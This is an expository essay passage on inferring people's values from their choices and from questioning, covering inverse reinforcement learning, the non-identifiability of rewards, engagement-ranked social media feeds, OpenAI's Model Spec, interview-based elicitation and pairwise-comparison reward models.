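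Describing a utopia is also harder than judging one. Yudkowsky once asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would be very careful and ask for advice. When Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give himself, Hanson preferred to wait until the question came up. Yudkowsky remarked that a being with a utility function shouldn't find it so hard to describe its perfect universe. But a utility function only scores the options it is given. A woman may know which of any two soups she prefers and still be unable to write the recipe for the best possible soup, because she would have to search through every possible soup. Hanson defended himself by saying that it makes sense to work out preferences in most detail for the situations most likely to arise, and he didn't expect to meet a genie. That is a good reason for not having an answer ready, and it suggests that he would have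 to construct one if he ever needed it.

### Too far away, or kept there?

Hanson's account mostly fits the view that preferences are real but hard to put into words. The dots on the horizon have definite sizes, and the sailor's only problem is that he is too far away to judge them. He isn't lying about what he sees, and a closer look would help him.

If people hold some things sacred, they may be able to learn what they prefer but not want to. They could look more closely at love, for example, but don't because they want to see it as the rest of their group does. They only have to avoid working out what they would trade for it. This is not quite self-deception, since they need not believe anything false or flattering about their motives. Because their reason for not knowing is social, better questions may not help. If distance is the whole problem, the woman should be glad to compare an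 evening a week with friends against a warmer bedroom. If she holds friendship sacred, she may understand the question and be offended that the agent asked.

In the conversation with Callard, Hanson also considers the more radical possibility that people mainly have habits of planning their days, and that their grand goals are their small ones extended to distant matters they have never had to plan for. Callard likewise suggests that people may not have worked out what they want yet. If so, people have no definite values, at least at the general level, until they start pursuing their distant goals in practice.

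## Can values be recovered from behaviour alone?

If people can't say which of their general values matter more, an observer could look only at what they do instead of asking. Economists have long done this with purchases. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers do it with longer stretches of behaviour, in which each step affects what the person can do next. They call the method *inverse reinforcement learning*.

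In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its *reward*, a number that scores how good an outcome is. For chess, a designer can award 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is much less clear how to score scrambling an egg. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed working backwards from behaviour to reward. The program watches someone who can already scramble eggs and looks for a reward that would make their movements sensible.

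A program that copies a person's behaviour is useful only in situations like the ones it learned from, whereas a reward inferred from that behaviour can also guide choices in new situations. Economists, who developed much the same mathematics independently, infer preferences for the same reason. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little evidence of what a lower tax would do. The economist Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danish car owners wanted from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off and reduce pollution. The largest published use of the AI method that Rawat and Rust know of drew on 110 million Google Maps trips. Researchers inferred from these trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations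 improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### What ten choices show if she chooses well

The usual method assumes that people choose well apart from random slips, and that they slip less often when one option is much better. If a central flat is worth *C* to the woman and a suburban one is worth *S*, the chance that she picks the central one is

P(central) = e^*C* / (e^*C* + e^*S*).

If the two flats are worth the same, the chance that she picks the central one is one half on each trip. If the central flat is worth 3 more, the chance is 95% on each trip and 62% for all ten. If it is worth 3 less, picking it ten times in a row is practically impossible. The observer concludes that she likes something about these flats but still cannot tell what it is.

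The observer would have learned more if she had sometimes slipped. If she had taken a suburban flat on one trip in ten, the formula would give a difference in value of about 2.2. Since she never did, the observer can tell only that the difference is large. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, found something similar for people who are still discovering what they like. If the observer knows only that a learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, they can work out which option is best but not, in general, how much better it is. If the learner also slips in the way the formula describes, the observer can gradually recover the scores of all the options, apart from an arbitrary constant.

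Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about their values. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change anyone's choices, and neither does giving a walker 5 points for entering a neighbourhood and taking them back when the walker leaves. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that changes like these are essentially the only source of ambiguity, provided the observer knows how the person chooses, how much they discount the future and what each action leads to.

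Observers rarely know everything that affects a person's choice. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that whatever the observer leaves out can end up in the reward they infer. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly believes it is closed will seem to dislike bridges.

A reward function also doesn't show which things a person wants as a means to others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having flu. A utility function can score both outcomes but can't represent that she values one because of the other. If a woman likes central flats only because her office is nearby, a helper who treats a central location as an end will keep her there after the office moves. *Misalignment from Treating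 Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case in which even a slight confusion of means with ends leads a system that maximises the learned reward to serve the person's real ends very badly.

### A planner and a reward

So far, the observer has assumed that the woman chooses flats she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a *reward*, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases and mistakes included. They prove that even if the observer can predict what the person would do in every situation, any reward fits that behaviour when paired with the right planner.

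The proof is short, because one possible planner produces exactly this behaviour whatever the reward is. For the woman, the possibilities include these:

| Planner | Reward for a central flat | Reward for a suburban flat | Her choice | What a helper should find her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Central | A central flat |
| Perverse: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Central | A suburban flat |
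| Indifferent: picks central flats whatever the reward | Any number | Any number | Central | Whichever has the higher reward |

All three planners predict the same choice from the eleventh list and every later one, so further viewings can't distinguish between them. The difference between the planners matters only for helping her, not for predicting what she will choose from those lists.

If the letting agent could rule out none of these, he could do no better than toss a coin. Whichever kind of flat he chose, she might hate it and love the other, whereas a coin toss limits the expected loss to half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, that whatever a helper does, the loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the action whose worst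 case is least bad, given the rewards that fit the data. That is sensible once the data have excluded most rewards, but when they have excluded none, as here, it means tossing a coin.

### Why the simplest pair doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and the theory that a woman hates central flats and always picks what she hates seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A programmer can turn the good pair into the perverse one by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only a few characters longer.

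An indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, gives about as simple an explanation of a person's behaviour as a planner and reward can. Any pair that explains the behaviour must also generate it, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The indifferent planner needs only that program and an instruction to ignore the reward. Another very simple pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always chooses the action with the highest reward. If that pair were right, nobody would ever make a mistake, and smokers who want to quit would be doing exactly what they want when they smoke.

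A description that most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how mistaken the person is. For the students who priced goods after considering their Social Security numbers, it would have to include how far the number moved each student's price for wine, and why it moved the price of chocolates by a different amount. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, but their conclusion hardly depends on it. Even if the reasonable description tied for simplest, simplicity would give no reason to choose it over its perverse twin. (The lengths also depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. They would have to know the right answer first.)

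### Don't people do this every day?

Many people find the result hard to believe, because they work out what others want all the time. If a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, everyone watching knows he is angry and means harm. They agree with one another and can predict what he will do next, and he would probably confirm their view afterwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so the onlookers must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong has suggested that evolution gave people similar mental equipment for reading one another. If so, the angry man's agreement adds little evidence, because he uses the same equipment to interpret himself. Successful prediction also adds little, since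 the perverse planner predicts the woman's choices just as well as the good planner does.

One critic objected that the same argument would prove that computers have no files. Someone who could simulate every particle in a computer would never need the idea of a file, and could not tell from the physics alone where one file ended and the next began. Yet files are still a good way to describe what a computer does. The critic argued that we can likewise give the word "values" a usable meaning just by assuming that, roughly, people's actions serve their values better than most other actions would.

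The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that an observer can make progress only with such an assumption. The assumption is enough to rule out the idea that the woman hates central flats. But it doesn't settle whether a smoker really wants the cigarette, and people agree less in cases like that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to one of Allais's problems was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

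Shared assumptions may also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose programmers train a system to detect clickbait using headlines that people click on but, in the programmers' view, don't really want to read. The system learns the programmers' judgement along with the facts about clicks. Most people might agree with that judgement for today's headlines, but nobody has checked whether the system would apply it sensibly to something quite different.

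### A doughnut on the way to lunch

Some researchers try to separate errors from wants by modelling particular kinds of error, then inferring the errors and the wants together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and a form of impatience. In its model, something *d* steps away has 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures how impatient the person is.

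Suppose *k* is 1, and Alice values a doughnut at 10 and lunch at a vegetarian café at 16. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is six. The doughnut is worth 10/5 = 2 to her and the lunch 16/7 ≈ 2.3, so she heads for the café. On the way, she comes within one step of the doughnut shop, with the café still three steps off. Now the doughnut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the lunch 16/4 = 4, so she goes in for a doughnut. Someone who foresaw this would take a longer route that avoided the shop.

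Evans and colleagues gave their program three trips by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and once took the long way round to the café. Counting meals alone would suggest that this person preferred doughnuts. The program, which allowed for impatience, put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%. Among 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. Both figures are close to an even split, and the margin of error on the second includes 50%. When the program did not allow for impatience, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random slip.

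The detour could also mean that the walker was heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. In another experiment, participants didn't know what the walker believed, and they explained the route by a false belief or a simple preference more often than by temptation.

Knowing the type of error isn't always enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that when people discount the future as Alice does, an observer generally can't learn enough about the reward from their behaviour to identify what would be best for them. The observer then needs other information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes a known limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour, and recovers a set of possible rewards instead of one.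 If the agent knew that the woman's mistakes never left her more than 2 points worse off, he could infer from her choice of a central flat that a suburban one was at most 2 points better.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people behave from cases where their goals are already known. The agent could pay the woman to find a flat for a client with a written list of needs, see where she goes wrong, and allow for the same mistakes in her own search. But she may make different mistakes when the flat is for herself, and he can't check this without knowing what she wants.

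Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, thinks that separating errors from values is the hard part. In his "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible experience, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open. Greater accuracy, which improves a model in most of AI, isn't enough here, because a perfectly accurate model of the woman would reproduce all her choices of flat, including any she would regret. To do better than she does, a helper has to know which of her choices to correct. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair".

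He accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks. If a driver who wants to get home misses the turning, anyone would call it a mistake, but nobody has a comparable standard for identifying mistakes in the design of a city.

Alice's lunch supports him. The program counts the doughnut as the mistake because its designers assumed that she wants whatever she would choose if delay made no difference. They didn't get that assumption from her behaviour. Someone who thought people should enjoy themselves while they can might call the detour the mistake, and could fit the same three trips. The program can still be useful, since most people may share its designers' view, and the designers have at least written their assumption down where others can dispute it.

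### A robot in a world of coloured squares

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a problem that would remain even if an observer could read the planner and the reward directly. He imagined a robot with a laser that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured squares. It predicts that any blue square it shoots will turn another colour, and it prefers to have as few blue squares as possible. An observer could read all this in the robot's program, but the real world isn't a grid of coloured squares, so it would still be unclear what the robot wants. Someone trying to help the robot could destroy blue objects, or put a filter over its camera so that nothing looked blue again. One reader answered that the robot wants whichever action leaves the fewest blue squares in its own model, and that this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent goal in the real world.

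People's beliefs about the world are also partly wrong, though this usually does little harm. The woman may misunderstand how sound travels through walls, but a quiet flat will still satisfy her if she wants quiet. It is harder to help her if she wants a flat with good energy and there is no such thing. The agent could look for flats that give her the right feeling, or for the light and high ceilings that usually produce it, or he could tell her that she is mistaken and see what she wants then. Her past choices are consistent with all three approaches.

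### Crisps, clicks and replies

Social media companies infer what huge numbers of people want from their behaviour. They predict which posts a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and show those first. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

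In their model, each user has a thoughtful self and an impulsive one. While the thoughtful self is interested, it gets a value *v* from each post and gives up *W* by not doing something else. After each post, it stays interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self moves on to the next post with probability *p*, whatever the thoughtful self wants. On average,

posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

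benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each line covers the time when the thoughtful self is interested, and the second covers the posts the user keeps viewing afterwards. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Posts | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Benefit to the thoughtful self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
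| Very hard to stop viewing | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A company that measured only the length of visits would see visits of 10 posts whether users were getting a benefit of 10 or none. If *p* rose any further, the benefit would be negative and the thoughtful self would stop opening the app, so the company would see use grow steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only *p*, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves users with no benefit. The company in their model wants only to make users happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading users' behaviour. But the model treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid.

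*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines how far real engagement departs from what users say they want, using a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

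Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and showed more out-group animosity (hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies), by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Time spent is therefore a tolerable guide to what people say they want in general, but a poor one for politics.

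Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what each person had said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. This is some evidence that people weren't just giving respectable answers, since someone trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected those attacks too. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, half of them chosen by Twitter's ranking, so a feed drawn from a larger pool might look quite different.

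A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the mismatch. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values that X's ranking promoted (−0.15).

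The posts people liked and reposted matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly did, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and that the ranking then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this directly, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. If they are right, a user who likes one post and argues with another may be acting on the same values both times. Twitter's mistake would then be to assume that people reply to what they want to see, and it could correct this without concluding that users' behaviour conflicts with their values.

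### What the method finds under each explanation

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward even if the person has no definite preference behind her choices. If the woman began choosing central flats because it rained on the first day, the method would score central flats as highly from her ten choices as if she had always loved cities. If her ranking is incomplete, the method puts an exact number on a trade-off she has never made. If she has competing rankings, it recovers whichever one she was using while the observer watched. For the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, fitting each task separately would give one reward for the choices and a different one for the prices. Fitting both tasks together would average the two and hide the conflict.

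Choices are better evidence than statements when people don't want to admit a preference, because a woman who wants a smart address can deny it more easily than she can avoid applying for one. But the observer still has to allow for how she hides the preference in her choices. The woman who took the flat on the avenue only when a balcony or a kitchen gave her an excuse chose the avenue twice and the side street twice. A method that gives each feature a fixed score and treats the remaining variation as mistakes would conclude that she doesn't care about the address.

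The method works best for preferences that are real but hard to put into words, as Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries suggests. If the letting agent also recorded which streets people stop and talk on, and varied that separately from the other features, he could learn that she would give up a bedroom to live on such a street. He still wouldn't know whether she wants the company or just likes to hear voices through the window. To find out, he would have to find a flat that offered one without the other, or ask her.

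## Can values be recovered by asking?

The letting agent could ask the woman whether she wants company or just likes hearing voices through the window. So far he has asked her what she wants in a flat and why she keeps choosing these ones, and both questions left her to find the words herself. He could ask something narrower, such as what she notices on the way from the station, or describe two flats and ask which she would take. People who build AI systems use the whole range of these methods, from written instructions to choices between two answers.

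### What an instruction is worth

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how its language models should behave. Under the October 2026 version, models should serve what people value, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Models should also draw on earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a person intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

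OpenAI limits how its models may use such guesses. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. The model also shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants the model's assumptions to be visible and easy to change, so that personalised answers don't steer people's choices without their noticing.

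*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec. A user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering the cake immediately would ignore his earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight. The model should ask whether he means this as an exception or would rather wait before deciding.

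Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cake example may be one of them. The user there has stated both of the preferences that conflict, so the model only has to ask which one applies today, whereas the woman looking for a flat has stated only one of hers. A model that followed these rules would look for large, quiet flats, because her instruction outranks anything it could infer from her ten applications. It could ask her about the applications, but the letting agent has already done that, and she said she didn't know.

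OpenAI has another reason to give instructions so much weight. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes warn that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's. An instruction is a decision as well as a piece of evidence, and the woman may be entitled to have people act on hers even if they could guess better. That is a good reason to show her the quiet flats. It is not a reason to expect that she will like them. (OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes.)

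People also differ in how well they give instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, set up an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The agents' deals varied at least as much as deals between people. They depended on who had written the instructions as much as on the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and reports that people's individual characteristics predict it. If so, two people who want the same thing can write instructions that lead to different results, and an observer who trusted the instructions would conclude that they had different values.

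People can express what they want and still get a bad result. MIT Sloan describes a 2025 contest in which entrants designed AI agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. These entrants knew they wanted a good deal but were wrong about how to get one. Instructions usually mix what people want with what they believe will achieve it, and the woman's "quiet" may just be her theory of how to sleep well.

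### "It depends"

When a question is very general, the answer options can affect people's responses as much as the wording does. The woman had no answer to "comfort or belonging?", but a survey that required her to tick a box would have recorded one.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed values in 24 language models rather than people. The researchers asked each model which of two values matters more, and used the answers to produce a stated ranking of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They produced a revealed ranking of the same values from the model's choices between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

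When the models had to choose every time, the correlation between their stated ranking of values and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely from model to model. The researchers then allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions and built the stated ranking from the remaining definite answers. Between 48% and 100% of the answers were now neutral, but the rest matched the models' choices much better. For one large model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices were left to rank the values reliably.

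This does not show that people would respond the same way. But researchers who survey people must also decide how to treat "it depends". If they force a choice, they will count some arbitrary answers as values. If they drop the neutral answers, they will measure the gap only where the question was easy, and it will probably look smaller.

### Letting the model ask the questions

A person who writes an instruction has to foresee the cases it will cover, whereas in an interview the interviewer can supply them. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a language model interview people for a few minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the version, the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up cases for the person to judge.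 A model then used the conversation to predict the person's judgements of new cases.

These interviews often led to better predictions than instructions that people had written themselves. Participants also found the interviews less effort than writing instructions, and said that the questions raised points they had not thought of.

Interviews also have an advantage over observation, because an interviewer can ask about flats that don't exist. The agent could wait years for a quiet, central flat at the right rent, but he can ask the woman today whether she would still take the flat above the bar if the bar closed. Her answer is only a prediction about herself, so it may be wrong. But a good interviewer lists the features to consider, and the people who chose between a hundred pairs of homes reported fairly accurately how much they cared about features listed for them.

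Later researchers have tried to train models to ask better questions. In a 2024 study by Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues, a model practised on everyday requests, and the researchers trained it on the questions that made a good final answer more likely. After two rounds, its answers beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks. However, the interviewees were language models playing characters from written profiles. This makes practice interviews easy to produce, but every character's tastes were written down before the interview began. A model trained this way gets no practice with people who have no preference to discover, so it may keep asking them questions when there is no answer to find.

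### What do you look at?

Joe Edelman, who designs ways of finding out what people value, would ask the woman what she attends to. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) starts from what he calls an *attentional policy*, a habit of looking out for a certain kind of thing in a certain setting. One person looks for witty things to say to colleagues, and another looks at the price of everything in a shop. Edelman thinks such habits reveal more than the final choice does, because they determine which options the person notices.

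In Edelman's interview, the interviewer first asks what the person attends to in a familiar setting, then asks for recent examples. People who really look for chances to be open with their friends can name a few recent ones, including some they passed up. They also know when they don't look for such chances. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable when he gives directions to a stranger.

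The interviewer then finds out whether the habit is only a means to something else. A driver watches the road to avoid a crash, and would gladly look at the scenery if a machine could guarantee his safety. But someone who is honest with her friends may see honesty as part of what friendship is, even if she has also noticed that it brings her closer to people. If a clone could do the honest talking and bring her all the benefits, she would still want to do it herself. Edelman counts only habits like hers as values.

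Asking addresses whether a person wants a thing for its own sake, which no record of behaviour can settle. The agent might learn that the woman looks into café windows on her way from the station. He could then ask whether she would still want to live in the city if she could have the same friends in the suburbs. If she says she would, because walking past lit windows is part of what living in a city means to her, he shouldn't send her to a friendly village.

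Edelman would also use these answers to decide which choices count. In his example, Janet takes a miserable job because it is the only way she can feed her children. She also believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that belief had guided her search, Edelman would expect her to have considered many ways of being responsible, and he would count the job as a *meaningful choice*. He would not count it if she had just looked for anything that paid. He says she really prefers a better situation in which she could choose by her values.

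That may be true, but Janet does want her children to eat, and an adviser who set her choice aside could overlook the most urgent thing in her life. The method also tends to make people's values look more attractive than their choices suggest. If a woman wants a prestigious address in order to impress her colleagues, the address is a means, so Edelman's questions would exclude it from her values. They might also exclude her colleagues' admiration if she said she wanted it for her career.

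In 2021, Edelman did not claim that his interviews could work on a large scale, and he accepted that they demand more introspection and eloquence than choosing does. Three years later, he, Oliver Klingefjord and Ryan Lowe tried a version of them. A language model interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, one of them for advice about abortion. For each person, it wrote a card summarising what they thought the AI should attend to. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Of the participants, 89% felt the process had represented them well, and the same share thought the outcome was fair even if other people's values had come out ahead of theirs.

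Those are high figures for a subject like abortion, but they show only that people were satisfied with the cards, not that the cards were accurate. Many of the Swedish voters who looked at altered survey answers were also satisfied, and defended opinions they had never expressed. A stricter test would be to hide some of each person's choices and see whether a stranger could predict them better with that person's card than with someone else's.

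### Two answers side by side

At the concrete end, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, without having to describe anything. This is still a stated preference, since the rater usually doesn't have to live with either answer, but it is about two specific answers.

Developers generally turn such picks into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) is the score of answer A and *r*(B) the score of answer B, then

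P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))),

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. This is the same rule that gave the chance of the woman picking a central flat, rearranged to show that only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 1 more than B, exp(−1) is 0.37, and the rater picks A with a probability of 1/1.37, or 73%.

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that the rater picks A |
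|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

A developer looks for the scores that make the raters' picks most probable. A program called a *reward model* learns to give such scores to answers no rater has seen, and the developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly.

The method can capture things that nobody knows how to specify. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. In less than an hour, a person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been much harder.

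The formula rests on a strong assumption about the rater, that each answer has one score whatever it is compared with. The gaps between scores therefore have to add up. If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 point, so A is 2 points above C and the rater should pick A over C 88% of the time. Suppose he actually picks C over A 73% of the time, because each pair draws his attention to something different. The formula then fits best by giving all three answers the same score and predicting 50% for every pair, which is also how it would describe a rater who had no preference among them.

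Pooling different people's picks causes a similar confusion. If 73 out of 100 raters always choose A and the other 27 always choose B, A scores 1 more than B, just as it would if every rater chose A 73% of the time. A developer who saw only the scores would give everyone A, including the 27 who always reject it.

Comparisons also reflect influences that the rater would reject. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that an answer's assertiveness distorted people's judgement of how many factual errors it contained. Few raters would say they want an answer that "sounds sure of itself". An interview would probably miss this influence, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't mention that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. The scores include the influence but don't separate it from the qualities raters do want, so a model trained on them may learn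 to sound sure of itself.

### Turning choices back into principles

Comparisons leave the developer with numbers that nobody can read. In 2024, Arduin Findeis, Timo Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a way to turn them into sentences, which they called *Inverse Constitutional AI*. (In the original constitutional AI, developers write down principles and a model applies them to answers. Here the principles come last.)

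A language model first takes each pair and the person's pick, and generates principles that could explain the pick, such as "choose the shorter answer". A program then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests how often it would have led to the person's picks. The principles that do best form a short list. To check the list, the researchers give another model only the list and the pairs, and count how many of the original picks it reproduces.

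A list that reproduces a person's choices may still be wrong about what matters to them. "Choose the central flat", "choose the small flat" and "choose the noisy flat" would each reproduce the woman's ten choices. Showing her the draft is attractive because she might be able to say which is right, since it is easier to recognise a good description than to write one.

Her reaction means little until the agent has also checked the draft against choices that it was not based on.

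| | The draft predicts her new choices | The draft does not predict them |
|---|---|---|
| She endorses it | She probably had a preference and lacked the words | The draft is vague or flattering, or she is being agreeable |
| She rejects it | She is hiding something, regards the choices as mistakes, or sees that the draft names the wrong feature | The draft is wrong |

People accept descriptions of themselves so easily that their agreement alone is weak evidence that a description is accurate. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same text, telling each of them it was a personal description based on a test. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Most people looking for a flat would accept a description such as "you like a home with character" just as readily.

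When a person rejects an accurate draft, what he says and chooses next can help the agent understand why. Suppose a rater has picked the longer answer in nearly every pair but, when told this, says he doesn't care about length. If he then starts picking shorter answers, favoring length was probably a mistake he was glad to correct. If he says the longer answers were more thorough, the developer can test this with pairs in which the shorter answer is the thorough one. If he keeps picking long, empty answers while denying that he cares about length, something is stopping him from seeing or admitting what he likes.

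### Questions that supply the answer

An interviewer who helps someone put a preference into words may also supply the preference. The question "Do you like streets where people stop and talk?" helps a traveller who has always liked such streets. But a traveller who has never thought about them may say yes because they sound nice, remember having said so, and look for chatting neighbours on her next trip. The interview would then predict her later choices very well because it had caused them.

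Software can shift opinions in this way. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Li and colleagues looked for something similar in their own experiment. They compared the judgements of people the model had questioned with those of people who had instead written instructions, and found no systematic shift. That rules out a large push in one direction, but the model could still have influenced individuals in the way that would worry the letting agent. If an interviewer talked one person into liking balconies and another out of it, the average would stay the same.

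The safest check is to compare the interviewer's description with choices the person made before the interview, since the interview can't have changed them. The woman's ten applications are such choices, but they fit nearly any account of why someone would want a small, noisy, central flat. Otherwise, two interviewers could question her separately, one starting with streets and the other with rooms. If their descriptions largely agree, she probably had those preferences before the interviews. If the first reports that she loves street life and the second that she hates cleaning, each interviewer's first question probably shaped the description. The agent could also wait a month and show her both descriptions.

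This costs more than a single interview, and a company with millions of users is likely to skip it. A partial substitute is to keep what people said separate from what the system inferred, as OpenAI asks its models to do. Users can then at least notice that the model inferred a taste for balconies that they never stated.

### Asking someone who is hiding, or who has no answer

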